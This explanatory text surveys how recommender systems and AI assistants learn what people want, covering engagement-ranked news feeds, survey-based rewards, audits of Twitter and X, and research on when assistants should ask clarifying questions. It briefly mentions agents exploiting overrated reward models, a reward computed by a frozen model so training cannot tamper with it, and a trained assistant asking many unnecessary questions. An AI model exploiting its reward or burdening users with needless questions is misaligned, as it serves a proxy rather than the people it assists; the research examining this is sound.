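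A model can learn the probabilities from records of behaviour. Those records don't show how much a reply is worth compared with a like, so people at the company have to decide. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, explains that the weights reflect how strongly each action is thought to indicate value. Companies then compare formulas by testing them on users and, as Milli and colleagues note, look for the ones that keep people coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) adds that individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.

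In reinforcement learning terms, such a score is an expected immediate reward with a discount factor of zero, so it ignores how a story affects what the reader will do next.

### A reinforcement learning system for news

In 2018, researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Microsoft tried to account for those later effects with *DRN*. Its state describes the time of the request and what the reader has clicked on over periods from the last hour to the last year. Its action is a story, described by features such as its publisher, topic and recent clicks, and how often the reader has read about the same subjects. These features let a neural network score stories that were not in its training data, which is essential for news because the average story in the data got its last click 4.1 hours after publication.

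The paper gives the example of a reader, Mike, who is equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and a basketball story about Kobe Bryant. After the alert he will need no more storm news, but after the basketball story he will probably want more basketball. Suppose he clicks on either story with probability 0.3, and the chance of another click at the next step is 0.1 after the alert and 0.3 after the basketball story. With the paper's discount factor of 0.4, the alert is worth 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 and the basketball story 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the system shows the basketball story. The paper uses this example to argue for considering the future, but Mike might well have been better off knowing about the storm.

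The reward is

click + 0.05 × activeness

where a click counts as 1. Activeness measures how often the reader comes back. It starts at 0.5 and decays over time, and each return adds 0.32, up to a maximum of 1. For a reader who returns after exactly a day, it has fallen to 0.18, and the return restores it to 0.50. A reader who returns after eight hours reaches 0.67 instead, which adds just under 0.01 to the reward. That is tiny compared with a click, but in live use readers clicked on only about 1% of the stories they were shown, so the average story earned only about 0.01 from clicks as well.

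The researchers chose the weight of 0.05 and the discount factor by searching for the values that gave the highest click rate. They had added return visits because clicks were an incomplete measure of satisfaction, but they still used clicks to decide how much return visits should count. The low discount factor also keeps the horizon short, since a click five steps later counts only 1% as much as an immediate one.

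A recommender also has to try stories that it may be underrating. The simplest way is to show a random story now and then, as the Atari system took random actions, but most random stories don't interest the reader. DRN instead makes a copy of its network and changes every weight in the copy by up to 10%. The two networks are similar, so the copy's suggestions are usually close to the reader's interests. DRN mixes the two networks' choices into one list, and if readers respond better to the copy's stories, it moves the main network slightly towards the copy.

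The researchers first tested the system on six months of records from a commercial news app with 541,337 users. The records contained clicks only on stories that the app had already shown, so the researchers could learn little from them about exploration or return visits. In a month-long live test, they divided 64,610 users among ten algorithms. The table shows the click rates and the similarity among the stories that people clicked on. Lower similarity means more variety.

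| System | Click rate | Similarity of clicked stories |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method (HLinUCB) | 0.85% | 0.132 |
| New network, immediate reward only | 1.00% | 0.155 |
| With future rewards | 1.11% | 0.194 |
| With return visits added | 0.89% | 0.171 |
| With random exploration added | 0.83% | 0.191 |
| With exploration by altered copy instead | 1.13% | 0.122 |

The full system got a third more clicks than the best existing method. Planning ahead raised the click rate but also made the clicked stories more alike, as the basketball example suggests. Adding return visits to the reward reduced clicks by a fifth, but the change in exploration more than made up for the loss. The paper says the return-visit component helped make users more active, but it gives no figures for how often they came back, and nobody asked readers what they thought of the news. The experiment therefore shows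 only that reinforcement learning can increase clicks.

### A proposal to optimise for reflection

Two years earlier, in *Optimizing the news feed*, Christiano (2016) had separated choosing what a feed should optimise from finding a ranking that achieves it. Machine learning can help find the ranking once somebody has chosen the goal. He proposed showing people what they would endorse on reflection. A platform would survey users in detail about what they wanted to see, train a model to predict those preferences, and optimise the feed for the predictions. This applies the idea of predicting slow judgments to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

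Facebook was already doing some of this. Its *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016), published ten months before Christiano's essay, describes a panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience every day. The company also surveyed tens of thousands of people daily, asking them to rate how much they had wanted to see each story from one to five stars. In the discussion after the essay, Christiano described his proposal as a more formal version of this procedure. Facebook used surveys to make occasional corrections, such as lowering the rank of posts that begged for likes, whereas he wanted the survey answers to be the objective.

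Wei Dai, who has often debated Christiano, asked why any company would do this. Dai would have been surprised if one did it out of public spirit, under government pressure, or because users paid for a better feed or moved to a competitor. Dai reasoned that Facebook must have seen the complaints about its feed coming for years, so what it was already doing was the best guide to what it would do in future. Dai also pointed to a press report that Facebook was relying less on its survey panel and judged each change by several measures, including engagement, time spent and advertising revenue.

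Christiano replied that machine learning had only recently made the idea practical and that public demand for it was growing. A company that openly optimised for things its users didn't want could damage its reputation, especially with the engineers it hoped to hire. He also expected that services like Facebook would eventually maximise total welfare and take their share as payment.

In his economic argument, one feed is worth 5 a month to a reader and earns the company 3, while a more compulsive feed is worth 3 to the reader and earns the company 4.5. The total is 8 for the better feed and 7.5 for the compulsive one. If the reader pays 1.75 for the better feed, the reader ends up with 3.25 and the company with 4.75, so both gain. But this bargain requires that readers can tell in advance which feed is better and that the company offers them the choice. One reply to Christiano noted that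 in many economic models, such as the standard model of monopoly, market outcomes do not maximise total welfare. A social network may be close to a monopoly, because a user who leaves also loses contact with friends who stay.

Christiano gave a probability of more than 50% that within five years a Google or Facebook service would survey users in detail about what they wanted to see and explicitly optimise for their answers. Facebook partly did this. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes using surveys to show people more of what they want to see. An update in July 2020 extended the method to predicting which posts people would not want to see, based on surveys and on actions such as hiding or reporting a post.

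Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as optimising explicitly for survey answers. If the answers only have to influence the ranking, it came true, but Facebook's star ratings nearly met that standard before Christiano made the forecast. If the answers have to be the main objective, the evidence favours Dai. Milli and colleagues, writing more than eight years after the essay, call the platforms' use of stated preferences minimal and say that engagement still dominates ranking decisions.

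### Turning survey answers into a reward

A service can ask readers a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" about a small sample of posts, and train a model to predict the answer from the post, the reader and the reader's past behaviour. It then adds the prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight. Buttons such as "Show less" provide more feedback without a survey.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a day-long workshop about such methods with 18 experts from industry and academia, including people from seven major platforms and former employees of an eighth. In Milli and colleagues' summary, the participants agreed that many platforms have built models of survey answers and use them in ranking. They also agreed that the answers usually correlate with measures of a platform's integrity, and that using them can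 increase user retention. This is testimony from people who have seen the companies' internal experiments, which outsiders can't check. According to the review, the main barriers to wider use are the quantity and quality of the data and complicated trade-offs.

Survey answers are scarce. If a service shows a million readers 30 stories each in a day and collects 20,000 answers, it has one answer for every 1,500 stories shown. With so little data, the model's predictions stay close to the average, which reduces their influence on the ranking. If a least-squares prediction has a correlation of r with the true values, its standard deviation is r times theirs. Suppose r is 0.6 for clicks and 0.3 for survey answers, and a designer scales clicks and answers to the same spread and gives their predictions equal weight. The predicted clicks will then vary twice as much as the predicted answers, so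 they will largely determine the order of the stories.

The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,000 heavy users and 9,000 light users see a new kind of story, and that 80% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users like it. Overall, 44% of these users like it. If 5% of heavy users and 1% of light users answer the survey, the service gets 50 answers from heavy users, 40 of them positive, and 90 from light users, 36 of them positive. In total, 76 of the 140 answers are positive, or 54%.

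The service can correct for this by dividing each group's answers by its response rate:

(40/0.05 + 36/0.01) / 10,000 = 0.44

This works because the service knows who is a heavy user and how often each group responds. It fails if readers' opinions of the stories affect whether they respond. If annoyed readers are twice as likely to respond as satisfied readers with the same habits, the service can't see this in its records, and the model will overestimate how much people dislike the stories.

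Even a representative survey of this kind collects quick judgments. A reader who gives a story four stars has usually thought about it for a few seconds, without checking whether it was true or waiting to see whether it was useful. Readers may also answer as the person they would like to be. According to Fortune (2017), Facebook distinguished each user's "behavioral self", which clicks, likes and shares, from an "aspirational self", because many people said in surveys that they liked news stories more than their clicks suggested. The distinction resembles the model of impulsive and reflective selves, but the aspirational answer may not be the considered one, because some people may have felt that they ought to like news.

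The Partnership on AI warns that optimising only for survey responses is likely to fail in predictable ways, and recommends combining surveys with other research on users. For example, the service could ask a small group of readers a month later which stories they were glad to have read, then check how well the star ratings had predicted their answers.

### What engagement ranking selects

Collecting survey answers is worthwhile only if they would lead to a different feed. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological list was a baseline that reflected the user's choice of whom to follow. The users then rated all the tweets in random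 order, without being told which list they came from. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the tweet's leaning and how it affected their opinion of each side.

The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

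| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
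| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But it was a bad guide for political tweets, because users valued the algorithm's choices less than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. News is often political, so this result matters more for a news service than the overall average does.

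Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness but less of the other three, because they assumed that people return to a platform that makes them feel good. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and the results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets. However, the participants were online workers who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also read every tweet carefully, whereas people normally scroll past many.

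### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and made a new timeline from the top ten. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they did not want to. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

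Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side became less common, while hostility towards the other side remained about as common as before. Such a feed could therefore be more pleasant while reinforcing what readers already believe. The feed tested did not significantly change how readers felt about either side compared with Twitter's own feed.

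The earlier audit of Facebook found the opposite for ethnic and religious groups, where ranking by engagement favoured people's own group and their considered answers did not. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a deliberate preference as well as an automatic reaction. If so, asking people to reflect for longer might not remove that preference, and a service that wants readers to hear from the other side would need to make that a separate goal.

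The experiment had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts by political opponents that its users would welcome. When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. Even with the small pool, the resulting timeline contained much less hostility towards the other side and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. But the experiment could only simulate a feed ranked by stated preference, so it can't show whether people would have used such a feed.

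### Replies to things people dislike

Epstein and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch in data from September and October 2024. They recruited 715 American users of X and measured their personal values with a standard scheme of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed. The researchers then calculated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

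People followed accounts that broadly shared their values. The average correlation between a user's ranking of the 19 values and how often those values appeared in the posts was 0.30. The correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so on average it favoured posts expressing values that mattered less to users. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

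Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies matched them much less, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, probably because people often reply to disagree. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but if each reply counts as 27 and every other action as 1, replies make up about two thirds of the total. An algorithm with weights like these can count an angry reply as evidence that the user values the post, show the user more posts like it, and count the angry replies that follow as further evidence.

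Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on users' own actions covered only 961 actions by 149 people. If the explanation is right, a company could reduce the mismatch by lowering the weight on replies, without running surveys.

### An experiment that changed people's feeds

An audit of single timelines can't show how a ranking affects people over time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

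*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching on the algorithm increased engagement and moved users' political opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. There was no detectable change in which party they supported.

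Switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the algorithmic feed leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. A chronological feed is therefore an imperfect baseline, because an algorithm may have influenced which accounts people follow. For the same reason, the audits of Twitter and X may understate the algorithm's total effect.

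The algorithm also ranked posts by traditional news organisations lower. The experiment doesn't show whether this left readers worse informed, but a service that wants to improve people's understanding of the news can't assume that ranking for engagement will favour professional reporting. The change in opinions is a further problem for any reward based on user behaviour, because the feed can alter the preferences it is supposed to serve.

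### The case for engagement

None of this makes a chronological feed better. *Ranking by Engagement* reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds are typically 1–9% more likely to use the platform on a given day in the long run, and spend at least 10% more time on it. When Meta tested chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Some of the lost time may have been scrolling that people wanted to avoid. The difference in daily use is better evidence that people value ranked feeds, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than continuing to scroll.

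The Partnership on AI points out that a system without engagement has no users, whether it depends on advertising, subscriptions or charity. A news service that offered only long reports on public finance might get excellent ratings from its few remaining readers while most people learned nothing from it. It would also collect fewer answers that it could use to improve.

Engagement data are plentiful and arrive quickly enough for news. By the time a typical story in the DRN data got its last click, a survey might have collected only a handful of answers about it. Engagement can also be more trustworthy than survey answers, because saying that foreign reporting is important takes no effort, while reading a long article about Sudan takes twenty minutes. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements for similar reasons. Engagement is hard to fake only for real people, though,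 since automated accounts can produce false clicks in large numbers.

*Better Feeds* (2025), by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), recommends that platforms optimise for long-term value to users, and objects to rankings that put clicks and likes ahead of stronger signals of that value. It rejects the idea that the only alternative to today's default feeds is a chronological feed. Optimising for long-term value need not reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which lowering the rank of hostile political posts on Twitter did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. In the platform experiments with clickbait and tabloid-style videos, showing less of this material eventually increased use. Dai's objection about incentives is strongest where a better feed would permanently reduce the time people spend on it.

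A service can keep most of the advantages of engagement data by using surveys to set the weights. Suppose a survey finds that readers who like a story rate it 0.6 stars higher than those who do nothing, and that those who reply rate it 0.1 stars lower. With these weights, story A from the earlier example scores 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.059, and story B scores 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.010. The annoying story, B, drops back below A. The service can still rank new stories within minutes because it needs only predictions of likes and replies.

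The right weights may differ between readers, since a reply can be a complaint from one person and a sign of interest from another. The weights would also need regular checks, because publishers will start writing for whatever the formula rewards. The reason for a star rating or a press of "Show less" is also unknown. A reader who rejects a story about an election may dislike the subject, the tone or the newspaper, or may have already read four others about it that morning.

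## Finding out what a person wants by asking

A service could ask that reader what was wrong with the election story. The answer would improve later choices, but each question takes time and attention, and people tire of a service that keeps asking. A system that treats the reader's reward function as unknown can ask only when the benefit of an answer is likely to outweigh the burden on the reader.

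### What a question is worth

Decision theorists worked out the calculation in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. The system gives each possible want θ a probability b(θ). The value of acting on these beliefs is that of the best available action:

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where U(θ, a) is how useful action a is to someone who wants θ. The net value of a question is then

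Σ p(y) V(b′) − V(b) − c

where p(y) is the probability of answer y, b′ is what the system would believe after hearing it, and c is the cost of asking. In words, this is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost.

Suppose a news service believes that a reader wants depth with probability 0.6 and brevity with probability 0.4. A right choice scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking the reader first subtracts 0.1. Guessing depth scores 0.6 on average. Asking lets the service choose correctly every time and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the question has a net value of 0.3. If the probability of depth is 0.95, guessing scores 0.95 on average and asking still scores 0.9, so guessing is better.

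Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If a right choice is worth 10 and asking still subtracts 0.1, then at a 0.95 probability of guessing right, guessing yields 9.5 on average and asking yields 9.9. A system that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would not take the stakes into account.

Real answers are less reliable. If the reader's answer matches what they want only 80% of the time, asking yields 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the original example, which still beats guessing. But if the probability that the reader wants depth is already 85%, depth remains more likely even after the reader answers "brevity" (0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 against 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12). The service would choose depth whatever the reader said, so the question would have no value even if asking carried no penalty.

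A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. Asking whether the reader is left-handed would settle something the service has no data on, but would not change which stories it picks.

### Estimating the value with a language model

In the method of Dong and colleagues, a language model supplies the probabilities. It estimates how likely each want is, imagines the possible answers to several closed questions, and estimates the probabilities again after each answer. The tests included guessing one of 100 animals, where success was worth 1, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases, where it was worth 10. By the count of Dong and colleagues, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives the average reward on the guessing tasks for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

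| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. A system with accurate probabilities should have done at least as well on average, because it would ask only when it expected a gain. The model therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

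*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Under its adapted rule, a model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed and asked a question if the answer would make the most likely one sufficiently more probable. An agent using this rule asked questions about as often as one with a simple question budget, but its reward was 4.5 points lower. Among the questions that passed the test, the model's estimates of their value had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a judge's ratings. The rule measured only uncertainty, not usefulness, which may explain part of the failure.

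*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids such estimates by using planning problems that a solver can solve exactly. A human operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and the solver computes how much worse the plan could be without each fact. This shows objectively whether a question was worth asking, but no solver can compute the value of a question about a reader's taste in news.

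### Asking about invented behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method, ReQueST, which lets a system ask about things that have never happened. If a system asks only about behaviour it has observed, several reward functions may fit everything it has seen. For example, if a reader has skipped several stories that were all long and about cricket, the service can't tell whether the length or the cricket put them off. Asking about an imaginary long story on the reader's favourite subject would help it find out which.

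ReQueST has three steps:

1. A program acts at random in the training environment, and a generative model learns from the recordings what situations look like and how actions change them.
2. The generative model invents sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels.
3. When the predictions are good enough, the agent plans actions that maximise the predicted reward.

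Computing the exact value of a question is impractical because the system would have to work out how the agent would behave after every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues instead generate four kinds of behaviour: behaviour on which the networks disagree, behaviour with the highest predicted reward, behaviour with the lowest, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. Behaviour with a high predicted reward is useful because it exposes cases that the reward model overrates, before an agent can exploit them.

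They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the system learned to recognise handwritten digits, but the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. The second was a navigation task in which the agent started near the goal in training and near a trap in the opposite corner in the test. The third was a car-racing game played from images. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of methods limited to questions about what happened in the training environment. In the navigation task, it identified every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods identified none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

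Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that the other methods would rarely come across the trap. Simulated users supplied all the labels using the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people can reliably judge invented behaviour, some of which may be too strange to interpret. In the racing game, the method worked best when the invented sequences had to be physically plausible. The random exploration in the first step can also be dangerous outside a simulator.

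### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

ReQueST finishes learning the reward before the agent acts. In an *assistance game*, learning and acting happen together. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe it as a game for two players, a person and an assistant, who both receive the reward

R(s, a_person, a_assistant; θ)

where s is the state, the two a's are their actions, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns more from what the person does. It can therefore benefit from asking, watching, or putting off a step that would be hard to undo. Deceiving the person gains it nothing, because the reward depends on the true goal and not on the person's rating.

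The theory of assistance games is hard to apply. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the starting probabilities, which no real user could state. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general. Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on small problems with fewer than 20 possible goals.

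Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks, following a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do very little, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most blocks wrong at first. AssistanceZero works better because it separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to plan.

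The assistant trained with a simulated builder, which the researchers based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert:

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rated by real people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
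| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When the assistant had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. The assistant could not speak, so the experiment shows that an assistant can learn from actions and corrections, but it did not test whether one can ask good questions. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply here because a single step to the left or right is almost impossible to rate.

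### Acting first and accepting corrections

If mistakes are easy to correct, an assistant may do better by acting than by asking. Suppose the news service shows a long article, and a reader who wanted a short one can swap it, which reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. The guess is right 60% of the time, so the expected value of guessing is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for asking first. If the reader has to get halfway through the article before noticing the mistake, the loss might be 0.3. The expected value of guessing then falls to 0.88, and asking is better.

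*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to an assistance game played in ordinary language. Before each move, its system, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking and of acting, including what it would learn from a correction. When a small model answered ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method tested that needed less help, counting both questions and corrections, when users could correct its answers.

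REVOIR was also tested on simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about six points below REVOIR.

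By contrast, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answers instead of checking what information was missing.

All of these tests used simulated users. On the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was acceptable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, such as asking a couple for their budget and then how much rent they would accept for a home with a garden.

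### Rewards that extend beyond the next reply

Most chat models have not learned to weigh questions in this way. RLHF usually compares single replies to the same prompt, so a question is judged against a finished answer. In the depth-or-brevity example, a rater who judges only the next reply gives the guess an average of 0.6 and the question 0, because the question produces no article by itself. Training on these ratings teaches the model to guess. If the reward also covers the reader's answer and the article that follows, the question scores 0.9 and training favours it.

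Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put this into practice. After each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for a few simulated turns. The reward for the reply is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score

where the length term penalises how much the user has to read and write, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a language model judges qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. In one coding example, a quick answer made wrong assumptions, while another reply asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the wrong answer. Rewards computed over two or three further turns strongly favoured the question.

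The table shows results with simulated users for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Assistant | Documents (similarity to target text) | Code (tests passed) | Maths (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Same model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The average improvement of 18.5% in the abstract is relative to the best baseline, and the gains in the table are only about two to four points. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant is better evidence. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longer with the model that had only been told to ask questions than with either of the other two, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions.

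CollabLLM also learned to ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, therefore reward the timing and the content of a question separately. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request, loses 0.3 if it fails to, and loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear one. Each question also earns

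0.3 × (log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply))

where a fixed copy of the model calculates the probabilities. A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.3 × log 3 = 0.33. Because the copy never changes, training can't raise this reward by altering the model that computes it.

On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Among 1,000 of them, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous questions and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three fifths of its requests would be unnecessary. Training also requires the correct answers, which designers don't have for a reader's taste in news.

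Besides guessing or asking, a system can hedge by giving a response that suits more than one kind of reader, such as a long article with a short summary at the top. If that response is worth 0.92 to either kind of reader, it is a better choice than a question that yields 0.9. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models to choose between guessing, asking and hedging, depending on a stated penalty. A good question helps only if the system then uses the answer well, which *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies as the remaining bottleneck.

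Rewards over simulated turns also depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Real users often say less than simulated ones, but *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that training a model with simulated users who volunteer less did not make it serve such people any better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead train the simulator to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from a real user's. This might make simulated conversations more natural, but a convincing reply may still differ from what that user would have said.

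### What choices, corrections and requests reveal

People also reveal what they want without being asked. In her Berkeley dissertation, Milli (2022), *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, treats each such signal as a choice that is approximately rational given what the person wants. To interpret it, a system needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for its own behaviour. Comparing two video clips is the simplest case because both options are on the screen. With other signals the alternatives are implicit, as these examples from a news assistant show:

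| Signal | Alternative | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of two summaries | Choosing the other | This one is better, though both may be poor |
| Shortening a summary by hand | Leaving it alone | The summary was long enough to be worth the effort of cutting |
| Switching the assistant off | Letting it continue | Its next action would have been worse than nothing |
| Pressing "don't show me this" | Scrolling past | The story was unwelcome, for an unknown reason |

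The same action can mean different things depending on what else the person could have chosen. If a reader clicks on a football story on a page that contains only football stories, the click shows which story looked best to them, but not whether they prefer football to politics. The kind of feedback people choose is informative too, since someone who switches a robot off probably sees a more serious problem than someone who nudges its arm. In Milli's experiments, demonstrations were most useful when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later.

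This approach fails if people act against their own considered preferences. Milli analyses an economic model in which a person chooses a menu of options, foreseeing temptation, and later gives in to it when choosing from the menu. Suppose a reader prefers an app that offers only an evening news digest to one that also offers an endless supply of short videos. A person who felt no temptation would have no reason to avoid the extra option, so the choice suggests that the reader would rather not watch the videos, a preference that records of what they watch in the second app could not show.

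Milli proves that a system can't recover the person's earlier preferences from what they consume if it ignores temptation, but can recover them by asking the person to compare menus. For n items, the number of comparisons needed for an exact answer grows as n² log n, so ten times as many items require more than a hundred times as many comparisons. For an approximate answer, the number grows as n log n. The result assumes that people correctly foresee their own temptations, but many people install a video app without correctly foreseeing how it will tempt them.

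A recommender system records too many kinds of user behaviour for its designers to model each one as a rational choice. Milli instead trusts one rare but explicit signal, such as a "don't show me this" button, and uses it to infer how well the other behaviours indicate value. Suppose that readers press the button on 1% of the stories they don't value and never on the others, whatever else they do with a story. If they press it on 0.2% of the stories they like and 0.6% of those they reply to, then they don't value 20% of the stories they like and 60% of those they reply to. The service can then treat a like as better evidence of value than a reply, without surveying anyone.

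Milli applied a model of this kind to millions of Twitter users and checked qualitatively whether it captured a sensible idea of value. The calculation above depends on readers being equally likely to press the button on any story they don't value. If people who write angry replies are especially likely to press it, the service will overestimate how often a reply means a story was unwelcome.

### Whether there is a preference to find

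All these methods assume that the person already wants something definite. REVOIR's simulated users have their preferences before the conversation starts. AssistanceZero's simulated builder was trained on building sessions in which people could see a transparent plan of the house. CollabLLM's simulated users each have a target, such as an existing article. Such experiments can measure how well a system discovers a goal, but not how well it helps someone form one.

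Real people often have only a vague idea of what they need. The couple with the two flats, for example, had no settled view about the garden. One participant in the CollabLLM study praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". That is useful, but it is hard to describe as finding a preference the participant already had.

Answers can also depend on the wording. A reader might say yes to "Would you like more background?" and no to "Would you like longer articles?", even though the service would show the same stories after a yes to either. The formula for the value of a question treats either answer as evidence of an underlying want. If the reader has no such want, the answers make the service more certain but not more accurate.

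Inconsistent answers alone don't show whether a person has a settled preference. The ten people who repeated their comparisons of AI answers made the same choice 68% of the time. They may have had a settled preference in every case but sometimes failed to express it. They may instead have had a firm preference in 36% of cases and chosen at random in the rest, which would also give 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Averaging repeated answers would help in the first situation, but in the second most of the averages wouldn't reflect any preference.

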